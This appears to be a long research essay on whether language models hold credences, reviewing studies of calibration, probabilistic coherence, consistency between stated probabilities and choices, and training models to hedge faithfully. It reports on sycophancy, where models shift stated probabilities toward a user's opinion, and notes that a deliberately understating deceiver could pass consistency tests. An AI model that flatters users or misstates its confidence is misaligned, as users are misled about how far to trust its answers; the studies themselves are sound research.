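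An ambiguous question can produce a similar spread that grouping will not remove. Suppose a researcher asks a model for the capital of Georgia 100 times, and it answers Atlanta 60 times and Tbilisi 40 times, always stating 99% confidence. Atlanta's sampled frequency is far below the stated confidence, yet the model may be nearly certain that Atlanta is the capital of the American state and that Tbilisi is the capital of the country. It has no single credence in "the answer" because the question does not pick out one claim, but it could still have a determinate credence in each of the two. The researcher can check by naming the state or the country in the question and seeing whether the spread goes away.

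Sharpening by post-training is harder to interpret. If training has squared the odds on every answer, a credence of 0.6 will show up as a token-level probability of 0.69, and reading the probabilities at a temperature of 2 will recover the 0.6. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* finds that temperature-adjusted probabilities are well calibrated, which is consistent with such uniform sharpening. But a temperature chosen to match accuracy yields a good predictor of success whether or not it recovers a credence. If training sharpens some answers much more than others, no temperature will undo it. The token-level probability then describes which answer the model has learned to pick, like the travel agent's "Chicago", and doesn't show whether the model has a degree of confidence.

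Models also learn habits of sounding sure. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model's stated confidence is just more generated text, because the model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. This would explain the round numbers and the crowding near 100%. If habit were the whole explanation, a stated 95% would be no evidence for or against a hidden credence. But stated confidence helps predict when a model will decline to answer, so in at least some models it reflects more than habit.

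The best case for a hidden credence is that a model can have an internal signal of confidence and fail to express it in the confidence it states. Evidence for this comes from Miao and Ungar's experiments and from *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), in which researchers trained Llama-3-8B to state better-calibrated confidence. Before training, the model stated high confidence in both its right answers and many of its wrong ones. After training, its final layers sent many of the doubtful errors to low confidence instead. The researchers take this to mean that training improved how the model turns internal activity into a stated figure, and did not simply lower its confidence everywhere.

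Training of this kind could also have taught the model to use information that had played no part in its confidence before. The two possibilities differ in what this information did before training. If it already made the model decline questions, hedge or check its work, it was functioning partly as a credence, even though the model kept saying "95%".

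## Do a model's probabilities fit together and guide its choices?

A number between 0 and 1 counts as a credence only if it relates in the right way to other credences and to action. A hygrometer reading of 0.7, for example, is not a credence. If Ana's credence that it will rain is 0.7, her credence that it won't should be about 0.3, and she should be more willing to take an umbrella than she was yesterday, when her credence in rain was 0.2. Herrmann and Levinstein made these two relations, coherence and use, conditions for a model to have beliefs. Researchers have tested models for both, mostly using the probabilities the models state.

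### Do the probabilities add up?

The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1. A day cannot be more likely to be rainy and cold than to be rainy. Two sentences that mean the same thing should get the same probability.

*Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) explains that a rational person with a credence of 0.6 in a claim will risk 6 euros to win 4 on it. If her credences are incoherent, meaning that they break the rules above, a bookmaker can offer her a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each look acceptable to her but together lose her money whatever happens.

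*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives examples from Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, which answered each question in a separate chat. The model gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that a non-Democrat would. Suppose it paid 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if a Democrat wins, and 55 cents for one that pays a dollar otherwise. Exactly one ticket would pay, so the model would lose 5 cents. It also gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that China would not, so buying both tickets at those prices would lose it 23 cents.

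The same model gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%. It also put the chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan at 3%, but the chance of a four-figure death toll at 10%.

These examples show that a model can fail each check, but not why. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for a pattern in the failures. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events and combined the answers into sums that should come to zero. One of them was

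P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

The chance of a rainy day, plus the chance of a cold day without rain, minus the chance of a day that is rainy or cold, must equal zero. The models' estimates broke rules like this in much the same way as people's do. The sums were closest to zero when they had as many added terms as subtracted ones, and extra added terms pushed the total up.

Zhu and Griffiths explain this with a theory of human judgment. On this theory, a person has a coherent underlying probability θ, draws N mental samples from it, and then pulls the result towards one half. If β is the strength of the pull, the average report is

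(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

If N is 8, β is 1, and the underlying probabilities in the weather example are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the reports will average 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, so the first two add up to 0.10 more than the third. But the reports for "rainy" and "not rainy" will average 0.34 and 0.66, which add up to 1, so the simplest check would not detect the inconsistency.

If this happens in a model, its credences are coherent but its words differ slightly from them, so by the matching norm the words would be at fault. However, Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their results also fit a rival theory, in which random noise corrupts the samples. Both theories assume an underlying probability, so their success in describing the errors is only indirect evidence that a model has one.

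The larger versions of each model were more coherent, but none was perfectly coherent. Freedman and Toni (2025) also tested models against the rules of probability. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites two other studies in which larger models broke such rules less often.

### Two routes to one probability

Current models mostly pass simple checks of whether their probabilities fit together. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven models and found that the probabilities each one gave to a set of exclusive possibilities typically added up to within 0.02 of 1.

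Potash's main test was harder, because it compared two ways of reaching the same probability. One item asks whether a textile plant will close. A newspaper reports that it won't, but the newspaper may be a careful source or a careless one, and the model has to judge which from its record. By the law of total probability,

P(closes) = P(careful) × P(closes if careful) + P(careless) × P(closes if careless)

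Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation. The correct values give 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. A model can get any of them wrong and still be coherent, as long as its direct answer for the total equals the sum calculated from its other answers.

Potash measured the gap between the two in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The average gap was 0.08 (1.5 percentage points) for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 (1.9 percentage points) for Claude Opus 5.5. It was 0.26 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

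The averages mix two kinds of problem. When the text supplied every figure and the problem was a plain calculation, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. That is weak evidence of credences, because two people who do the same sum correctly will agree whatever they privately think. Problems where the text said only that a source was "usually" right give better evidence, because the model had to come up with its own numbers. On the hardest of these, which concerned chains of linked claims, the gap was 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.23 for Opus, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. If one of Haiku's two figures was 50%, a gap of 0.80 would put the other at 31% or 69%.

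Some of this incoherence comes from unstable answers. Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings to separate gaps that persisted across wordings from those that didn't. Gemini and GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the same average gap of 0.26. But the persistent part was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. The persistent part can exceed the average because Potash calculated it differently and on fewer questions. Averaging over several wordings would therefore remove much of GLM's incoherence but not Gemini's.

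Longer reasoning did not make the models' answers more coherent. The two most coherent models wrote the least, about 400 to 500 tokens per answer, and when rewording a question made a model reason for longer, its coherence did not improve.

Within each model, larger gaps between the direct and indirect figures went with larger errors. This is partly inevitable, since two different figures for the same probability cannot both be correct. On questions with a large gap, the indirect figure was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% of the time for Haiku, so there is no general rule for choosing the more accurate figure. The more accurate figure also need not be the one the model holds.

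### When a user voices an opinion

Coherence also requires credences to change in line with Bayes' theorem. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models playing repeated games can update roughly this way, but do so less well as the game goes on.

Someone's opinion can be real evidence, so a model that moves towards it may be reasoning well. But models also tend to agree with their users too readily, a fault known as *sycophancy*. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by asking for the same probability with three versions of a prompt. The first mentioned nobody's opinion, the second said that a named person other than the user believed the claim, and the third said that the user believed it ("I believe"). If the user has no special expertise, the third version should shift the model's probability no more than the second.

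The questions concerned how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether it was acceptable in a given country. In all six models in the main comparison, the user's opinion raised the stated probability further than the third person's did. Starting from 50%, the average total shift would take Claude Haiku 4.5 to 54%, GPT-4o-mini to 60% and Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to 76%. GPT-4o-mini's probability shifted mainly because someone held an opinion, whoever it was. Llama's shifted almost entirely in response to the user's opinion.

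Atwell and colleagues also checked the stated probabilities against Bayes' theorem, using the model's own figures for everything in the formula. Suppose a model gives a claim 0.4, and says that a piece of evidence has a probability of 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. After learning the evidence, it should give the claim

(0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.57

Before a user gave an opinion, the models' typical error on this test ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B. Sycophancy increased the error when a model had already overshot. If the model said 0.70 in this example, an approving user might push it to 0.80. But if it had moved too little and said 0.45, the same user might push it to 0.55, which is closer to the right figure only because the model deferred to the user. Sycophancy can therefore make a model look more coherent.

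The fit with Bayes' theorem also depended on how the question was asked. When the researchers asked each model how many times out of ten it would call the claim true, the answers fitted less well than plain probabilities in five of the six models, and GPT-4o-mini's error rose from 0.20 to 0.42. Asking a model to predict how often it would call a claim true is evidently a poor substitute for sampling its answers and counting.

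Training can make a model's updates more coherent without making the model independent of other people's opinions. When Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B to imitate its own most coherent answers, its error fell, and the extra effect of the user's opinion dropped from 1.16 to 0.12 in log-odds. But the effect of a third person's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66, so the model had become more easily swayed by people other than the user.

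None of these shifts shows by itself that a model is dishonest. The user's opinion may raise the model's credence, in which case the model is too easily swayed but still reports its credence faithfully, or it may change only the words, in which case the report is insincere. Atwell and colleagues take no position on this, since they treat stated probabilities as behavioural commitments, not readings of an inner state. Telling the two cases apart would require evidence beyond the stated figure, such as what the model goes on to do.

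### What choices give away

A doctor who says that a patient is probably fine but orders an urgent scan may be more worried than she admits. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests language models for a similar mismatch between what they say and what they do. The researchers gave each model a patient's details and asked for the probability that the patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same details and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. Because the conversations were separate, the model could not adjust one answer to suit the other.

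The researchers used four medical settings with 200 cases each. Two drew on real records, one on structural heart disease and one on diabetes. The other two used statistical models, one of feverish children and one of crying children, built by an expert in children's medicine. The researchers tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with both minimal and high reasoning, all of which are now old, and repeated every request five times.

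Their first test is that a decision should carry no information about the patient beyond the stated probability. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of being ill. It sends 40 of them for treatment, of whom 18 (45%) turn out to be ill. Of the 60 it does not send, 12 (20%) are ill. In total, 30 of the 100 are ill, so the stated probability is perfectly calibrated. But if the model had treated all 100 as equally likely to be ill, it could have picked out a group more likely to be ill only by luck. Its choices show that it could distinguish between patients to whom it gave the same probability.

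The test does not require knowing how the model weighs a missed illness against a needless treatment. That weighting might lead it to treat all the patients it gives a 30% chance of illness, or none of them, but it would not help the model pick out which of those patients are ill.

All 16 combinations of model and setting failed the test. To measure how badly, the researchers predicted who was ill, first from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the decision together. The table shows the percentage by which adding the decision reduced the prediction's squared error. A figure near or below zero means the decision did not help.

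| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4 | 6.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 30.1 | 15.2 |

The researchers conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. That is fair for fever and diabetes, but in the heart disease setting every model's decisions added a lot. The averages for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning are also uncertain enough that they could be zero.

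A small reduction in error can also correspond to a fairly large difference between patients. In the invented example, where the gap between treated and untreated patients is 25 percentage points, adding the decision to the stated probability lowers the squared error from 0.21 to 0.195, or about 7%. A reduction of 5%, about the average for GPT-5 with high reasoning, would still mean a gap of about 21 points.

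A model can fail the test without concealing its credence. The test assumes that the harms of treatment and of missed illness are the same for every patient. If a model treats smokers more readily out of habit, and smokers are more often ill, its decisions will carry extra information about who is ill even if its stated probabilities are sincere. The researchers recognise that observing choices cannot separate such a preference from a belief, and they choose to count it as belief.

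The separate conversations could also produce a failure even when the model is sincere. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* had two models reason about a case several times and then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in a model's answers to a case. Two runs on one patient can therefore resemble two doctors who noticed different symptoms. The second doctor's decision reflects something that the first doctor's estimate left out, although both said what they thought.

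### Do choices move with the stated probability?

The second test in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* is whether a model's choices shift steadily as its stated probability rises. With two options, a model should diagnose the condition more often at 40% than at 20%. The test is harder to apply when the model can also decline, because it might have good reason to decline more often at 40%.

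The researchers sorted the cases into five groups by stated probability and looked for scores, one for each option, that would make the average score rise from group to group. Suppose ruling out the condition scores 0, declining scores 0.5 and diagnosing it scores 1. If a model rules the condition out in 80% of cases in one group, declines in 15% and diagnoses it in 5%, the average score is 0.125. If the shares in the next group are 60%, 25% and 15%, the average is 0.275, a rise of 0.15. The test result is the smallest rise from one group to the next under the most favourable scores. A negative result means that no set of scores makes the average rise at every step.

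The models did better on this test. The result was clearly positive in 9 of the 16 combinations, and in 6 it was consistent with no movement between at least two of the groups. Only Llama's choices about fever clearly moved in the wrong direction, by 0.011. Llama averaged 0.074 across the settings, slightly better than the 0.063 for GPT-5 with high reasoning, even though Llama had done much worse on the first test. Llama's choices followed its stated probabilities but also reflected a lot of information that those probabilities left out.

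The researchers also ran a coherence test much like Potash's on the same medical cases. The models were usually far less coherent than a simple statistical program trained on the true probabilities, and doing well on the tests of choice did not guarantee doing well on this one. Incoherent probabilities can still guide choices. For example, a nervous traveller may give a plane crash a higher probability than a crash of any kind, and avoid flying for that reason.

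### Why passing does not identify the credence

Suppose a model always states half its credence but bases its choices on its actual credence. When its credence that a patient is ill is 0.6, it says 30%, and when its credence is 0.2, it says 10%. Doubling the stated probability gives the credence, so the decision adds no further information. The choices also move steadily with the stated probability. The model therefore passes both tests, even though it understates its confidence every time.

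The tests allow this because they assume nothing about the model's preferences. A model that treats patients whenever it states a risk of 15% or more might be understating its credence, or it might be reporting its credence accurately and putting great weight on not missing an illness. The researchers prove that if a model passes both tests, some roughly rational agent who sincerely holds the stated probabilities would behave in the same way. They say that passing fails to refute the stated beliefs but doesn't prove that the model holds them, and that a sophisticated deceiver could pass.

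These tests leave a serious gap for the norm that a model's words should match its confidence. They can show that the words carry the information that guides the model's choices, but the norm requires the stated probability to be the right number. To find that number, researchers need to observe the model's choices when the stakes are known.

Bets are an obvious way to test whether a model's probabilities guide its choices. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models bet in the direction their stated beliefs favour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* cites their work among the evidence that models' stated beliefs and actions are inconsistent. This kind of test is easy to understand and doesn't require knowing the outcome, but it can miss some misreporting. Suppose a model states half its actual credence that a patient has an illness, and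 is offered a bet at even odds. If its credence is 0.6, it will say 30% but bet on the illness, and the test will catch the mismatch. If its credence is 0.4, it will say 20% and bet against the illness, and the test will find nothing wrong because an honest model with that credence would make the same bet.

Varying the odds gives a finer measure. If a bet wins 4 points when a claim is true and loses 1 when it is false, someone with a credence of p expects 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1 points, so she should accept when p is above 0.2. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* offered models such bets with four different payoffs. It also presented the same choices in two other ways, by telling the model to act if the probability was above 20%, or by telling it that a missed case was four times as bad as a false alarm. All three versions should produce the same decision.

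The cases involved screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. The researchers collected 16 answers from each model on up to 500 cases of each kind. From some of these answers they inferred one hidden degree of belief per case, which they used to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the cases correctly between 80% and 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A model's stated probability alone was nearly as useful. In the best models, it had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined.

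The stakes also showed whether a model's stated probabilities were on the right scale. A model that always halved its credences when stating them would accept the 4-to-1 bet whenever it said more than 10%, when the correct threshold is 20%. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models examined in detail, switched close to the instructed thresholds. Weaker models often switched in the wrong place, and in different places for the three versions of one choice. In particular, they often called something a bet worth taking only at a higher probability. The researchers leave open whether this is irrational, because a person who dislikes risk would do the same.

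In the kinds of cases these studies cover, the probabilities that capable models state predict their choices, and in GPT-5.6 Terra they do so on roughly the right scale. But none of these tests would expose the heater chatbot if it also recommended the heater and bet on its safety at every price its stated probability justified.

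## How well do models' words match their measured confidence, and can training close the gap?

Most people who use a chatbot ask a question and read the reply, without ever asking for a probability or offering a bet, so the matching norm has to apply to sentences such as "It was probably 1961". Checking such a sentence means comparing its *decisiveness*, which is how confident it sounds to a reader on a scale from 0 to 1, with a number for the model's own confidence. Yona, Aharoni and Geva proposed a score for this comparison in 2024, and several later studies use it.

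### Scoring a reply

Researchers first split a reply into separate claims. A claim's decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give it from the wording alone, and in practice another language model plays the reader. To measure the model's confidence in a claim A, the researchers ask it the same question k more times and count the replies that contradict A. In the version that Yona and colleagues set out in 2026,

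conf(A) = 1 − (number of replies that contradict A) / k

This is sampled frequency with an allowance for wording. "1961" and "August 4, 1961" don't contradict each other, so they count as agreement. The faithfulness of a reply with n claims is then

F = 1 − (1/n) Σ_i |dec(A_i) − conf(A_i)|

Suppose a chatbot says that a film came out in 1987 and that Anna Berg directed it. The first claim has a decisiveness of 0.95 and the second 0.90. When asked the same questions repeatedly, the chatbot nearly always gives 1987, for a confidence of 0.90, but it names other directors so often that its confidence in Berg is only 0.40. The gaps between decisiveness and confidence are 0.05 and 0.50, which average 0.275, so the reply scores 1 − 0.275 = 0.725. If the chatbot had said that the director "may have been" Berg, with a decisiveness of 0.50, the second gap would shrink to 0.10 and the score would rise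 to 0.925. Neither score depends on whether Berg directed the film.

A plain average over many replies would give a model too high a score on easy questions. A model with 0.95 confidence in nearly everything it says could score about 0.95 by always sounding certain. The researchers therefore sort replies into ten groups by confidence, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1, and give each group equal weight. A model that always sounds certain then scores about 0.95 in the top group, 0.05 in the bottom group and 0.5 overall.

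Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on this version, though they don't say which models they mean. They take 0.5 to be the score of any speaker whose decisiveness is unrelated to her confidence, and conclude that the models' words are weakly aligned with their confidence. But 0.5 is the right baseline only for a speaker at one extreme. If every reply makes one claim with the same decisiveness d, and replies are spread evenly over all levels of confidence, the score is

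1 − (d² + (1 − d)²) / 2

The table applies this to speakers who pay no attention to their own confidence.

| How the speaker sounds | Decisiveness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always certain | 1 | 0.50 |
| Always nearly certain | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| Always "probably" | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Always evenly balanced | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Random | anything from 0 to 1 | 0.67 |

A model could raise its score from 0.5 to 0.75 by saying that every answer has a 50% chance of being right, which would tell the user nothing. A model could therefore score 0.7 even if its wording had no relation to its confidence. Researchers need a second measure, such as the correlation between decisiveness and confidence, to find out whether a model hedges more on answers it is less confident in.

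*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models, all of them now old, on ten sets of questions. Without a request to express uncertainty, the models' average scores ran from 0.36 to 0.54, and they often sounded almost fully certain even when their repeated answers disagreed. Asking them to hedge when unsure, using the wording that worked best for each model and set of questions, brought the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. A model that said "probably" every time would do at least as well. In 14 of the 16 models, how confident the model sounded on a set of questions had little correlation with its measured confidence on that set (between −0.22 and 0.23).

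### How readers hear a hedge

These scores depend on what readers take a hedge to mean. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) bases its scale on a 2022 review of studies that asked people to put numbers on such words. The scale assigns "possible" to confidence between 0.40 and 0.55, "likely" to 0.55–0.70, "quite likely" to 0.70–0.80 and "very likely" to 0.80–0.90. "Impossible" covers everything up to 0.10, and "almost impossible" covers 0.10–0.20. The lower end seems wrong for ordinary speech, since a doctor who thought a patient had a one in ten chance of a stroke would not call it impossible.

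Liu and colleagues compared their automatic reader with human judgments. On short answers with a hedge added, its ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with people's ratings of the same hedges, and on 800 longer texts the correlation was 0.68. The set-up from the 2024 study had a correlation of only 0.21 on the short answers, so scores from studies that used different automatic readers are hard to compare.

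The better reader also measures decisiveness oddly, because it is instructed to rate how assertive a sentence is, not how likely the claim seems. One worked example in the instructions says there is little chance that anyone other than a certain novelist directed a film. It is rated 0.129, although a person reading it would conclude that the novelist almost certainly did direct the film. Another example, which says that some biological losses "are likely to play key roles" in evolution, is rated 0.267, while one saying that a man "was probably born" in a French town is rated 0.689. The two hedges mean much the same, so the difference in ratings may come from the surrounding sentences.

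People also differ in how they use hedges. Liu and colleagues note that usage varies with culture, language and setting, and that they tested only English. If a model uses "possible" to mean a probability of 0.5 and a listener takes it to mean 0.3, she is misinformed even though the model was sincere by its own scale. Eikema and colleagues suggest that a model could first estimate its confidence as a number, then choose words that a particular user would understand to mean that number. Giving the number would be less ambiguous, though people often find words more natural.

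A single confidence number may also leave out information the listener needs. Yona and colleagues point out that a model can be unsure because the question is ambiguous or because it lacks the information, and that these cases call for different hedges. A user who reads "It depends which Georgia you mean" knows to rephrase the question, while one who reads "I don't remember" knows to look elsewhere, yet the model's confidence might be 0.5 in both cases.

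Yona and colleagues acknowledge the objection that people prefer decisive answers to hedged ones, which may be partly why post-training makes models sound decisive. They reply that a model can hedge only the doubtful parts of an answer, such as one date or one line of code, and state the rest plainly.

### Does faithfulness have a target inside the model?

Yona and colleagues argue that a model can learn to be faithful, meaning that its words match its confidence, even if it can never learn to avoid errors. To avoid errors, it has to tell its true answers from its false ones, and the network may not contain the information needed to do that. Faithfulness only requires the model to detect that its confidence is, say, 0.6 and choose a hedge to match, whether or not six in ten such answers are true. That confidence is measured by how often the model would contradict itself, which its weights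 determine, so a developer can check its words without knowing the correct answers.

Yona and colleagues find some support in an experiment by Joglekar and colleagues (2025), who trained models to confess their misbehaviour. The models learned to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules, but this did not carry over to factual errors. Yona and colleagues' explanation is that a model cannot report an error it does not represent, though they think it does represent its uncertainty.

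A model may not be able to use everything its weights determine. It has to choose its hedge during a single run, without seeing the answers it would give in other runs. Choosing a suitable hedge may be feasible for short answers, since Nakkiran and colleagues found that small add-ons could often predict a model's answers from the question alone. It is harder when the answer follows long reasoning, because the model would have to predict where other chains of reasoning might have led.

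It also assumes there is one internal number to match. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of replacing repeated answers with another measure of confidence. The table shows the scores on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and works, when the models were not asked to hedge. "Probability of the answer" is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. "Probability of true" is the probability that the model would mark its answer as true when shown it.

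| Model | Repeated answers | Probability of the answer | Probability of "true" | Stated confidence | Stated confidence, pooled over 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Some of these scores are implausibly low. A model that sounds certain can score 0.02 only if its measured confidence is close to zero in every non-empty group, which is strange because models usually state high confidence. An error in scaling or grouping may explain part of the spread. Even so, GPT-4o-Mini's score hardly changes across the first three measures, while Llama's falls from 0.59 to 0.13, so the choice of measure can determine whether a model looks moderately faithful or unfaithful.

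Liu and colleagues measured confidence from repeated answers in their main experiments because many earlier studies did, and because the other measures matched the models' words poorly in early trials. The second reason is a bad one if the aim is to test honesty, because a measure of confidence should not be chosen for its agreement with the words it is meant to check.

Measuring confidence by counting repeated answers also requires a choice about how to count "I don't know." Suppose a model names Berg once and then, asked 20 more times, says each time that it doesn't know. Most people would say that the model was barely confident, but the formula gives a confidence of 1 because none of those replies contradicts the name. Liu and colleagues count an unclear case as half a contradiction, which could lower the figure to 0.5.

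The feasibility argument therefore shows that a model could learn to match any measure its developer chooses, if the model can predict that measure in time. It gives no reason to think the chosen measure is the model's credence.

### Prompts about self-awareness

The easiest way to improve faithfulness is to change the instructions. Liu and colleagues first tried 12 strategies, such as offering the model a reward for faithful wording, giving it a shy personality or comparing it to a light bulb that dims when it is unsure. Several raised the average score of all five models tested, by up to about 0.08, but none worked reliably for every combination of model and set of questions.

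MetaFaith uses a strong model to write instructions for the model being tested. The most successful instructions describe the tested model as very good at sensing its own uncertainty and include examples of hedges with the probabilities people attach to them. The method uses no training and no answer key, so its target is the model's own confidence. On PopQA, GPT-4o-Mini's score rose from 0.57 with a simple request to hedge to 0.75 with these instructions, and Llama3.1-70B's rose from 0.53 to as much as 0.74. Human raters preferred the replies produced with these instructions to those from the simple request 83% of the time.

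Liu and colleagues tested whether the talk of self-awareness mattered by removing it and keeping the examples of hedging. GPT-4o-Mini and Llama3.1-70B both still reached 0.69, so at least half of the improvement over the simple request came from the examples. The highest score, 0.75, is also what a model would get if it presented every answer as evenly balanced. We therefore can't tell from the score whether these prompts made models hedge where they were unsure or just made them hedge more.

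Liu and colleagues also tested methods designed to make confidence match the truth. In one, Fact-and-Reflection, a model states relevant facts and reflects on them before giving its confidence. With this method, GPT-4o-Mini's faithfulness on PopQA fell from 0.57 to 0.21. They conclude that calibrating a model to the truth is not enough to make it faithful, which is true by definition. The size of the drop is less informative, because a score so far below 0.5 could come from groups with few or no replies.

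### Training towards the truth

Lin, Hilton and Evans did the earliest training of this kind in 2022. They trained GPT-3 to state its confidence after each answer to an arithmetic question, in words or as a percentage. The target was the model's accuracy on questions of the same type. If it got 30% of a certain type of subtraction question right, it learned to express about 30% confidence on all of them, however sure it was of a particular answer.

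Damani and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Their model states a confidence q along with each answer. It earns a point if the answer is right, and loses the squared distance between q and the result, where 1 means right and 0 wrong. For an answer with a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

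The second term is smallest when q equals p, so the model can't raise its average score by misstating the chance. The first term grows with p, so the model also scores best by giving its most probable answer. When p is 0.6, the average score is 0.36 if the model states 60% and about 0.24 if it states 95%. *ConfTuner* (Li et al., 2025) builds a similar penalty into fine-tuning.

A rational person facing this reward would state her credence, as she would under the payments that economists use. Training instead adjusts the model's weights according to which answers turned out right, regardless of the model's own confidence, so p is the success rate on questions that the model cannot tell apart. If a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia in every run, the reward pushes its stated confidence towards zero. This makes the model more honest only if training also lowers its actual confidence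 in Sydney.

In a preregistered study, Cacioli tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence more accurately, using its own repeated answers. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and Cacioli gave each question a confidence label based on how many answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. These labels depend on the answer key, although Cacioli describes them as coming from the model's own sampling. If the model gave the same wrong answer all ten times, the label would be 5%.

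To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, Cacioli kept only the questions on which the model's most common answer was right. Nearly all of the 1,107 remaining questions were labelled with high confidence, so the model learned to express high confidence in everything. Its discrimination fell from 0.554 to 0.509, close to chance, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%.

Cacioli then put the other questions back, and discrimination rose to 0.774. When Cacioli shuffled the labels among the questions, discrimination was 0.501, so the gain depended on each question having its own label. But the retrained model used almost nothing except 5% and 95%. It was right 22.3% of the time when it said 5% and 77.1% of the time when it said 95%. It had learned to sort its answers into two groups rather than report degrees of confidence. Most of the labels had also been at the extremes, because the model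 had answered 963 of the questions correctly every time and 729 never. The result comes from an unplanned analysis of one small model, so it needs repeating.

### Training towards the model's own confidence

Eikema and colleagues had each of three small models answer 5,654 PopQA questions ten times. They measured how often the other answers contradicted each one, and added a hedge to match. If a model answered "Elmo" half the time when asked "Who pushed Big Bird?", those answers would become "It is possible that Elmo pushed Big Bird". They then trained each model on its own hedged answers, whether or not they were correct.

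| Model | Before training | Asked to hedge | Trained, hedge inside the sentence | Trained, hedge added at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The larger OLMo model scored almost as well on two other sets of questions, at 0.76 and 0.77, so it had learned more than which films were difficult. Its hedges also varied sensibly. When asked who directed *Anything Else*, it rated Woody Allen as very likely or certain in most samples, and a stray wrong answer as almost impossible.

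These are the best results here with a target inside the model, but they are only a little above the 0.75 a model could get by always sounding evenly balanced. Eikema and colleagues also trained a version that gives a number instead of a phrase. It did only slightly better, at 0.81 on PopQA, so finding the right words is not the main obstacle. The numerical version never gave a figure above 0.8, even when the model's repeated answers agreed almost completely. It stayed towards the middle of the scale, where mistakes lower the score least.

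Some of the trained model's replies would also puzzle a user. On PopQA, about 34% of its replies used "impossible" and another 20% used "almost impossible". When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the model replied that it was unlikely that Bryan Elsley had. "Unlikely" fits an answer the model gives in perhaps a quarter of its runs, but the user asked for a name and got one described as probably wrong. A model that gave a different name in each of 20 runs could call each name impossible, although one might be right. "I don't know" would be clearer, and the matching norm allows it.

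Eikema and colleagues also helped the automatic reader in this study by giving it examples of the scale they had used in training. When they trained a model with a different set of hedges, they changed the reader's examples to match. The new set scored 0.80, so the method does not depend on particular phrases. But the reader has to know how much confidence each hedge stands for, and most users would not know that.

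### When the labels go out of date

A label such as "possible" describes the model's confidence before training, but training changes the model. Suppose the model names Berg in four runs out of ten, so its answer gets the label "possible". If training on that answer raises the share to eight in ten, the label now teaches the model to understate its confidence. Yona and colleagues call this a bootstrapping paradox. Models seldom hedge unprompted, so developers have to show them examples of hedging, but fixed examples become outdated as the model learns.

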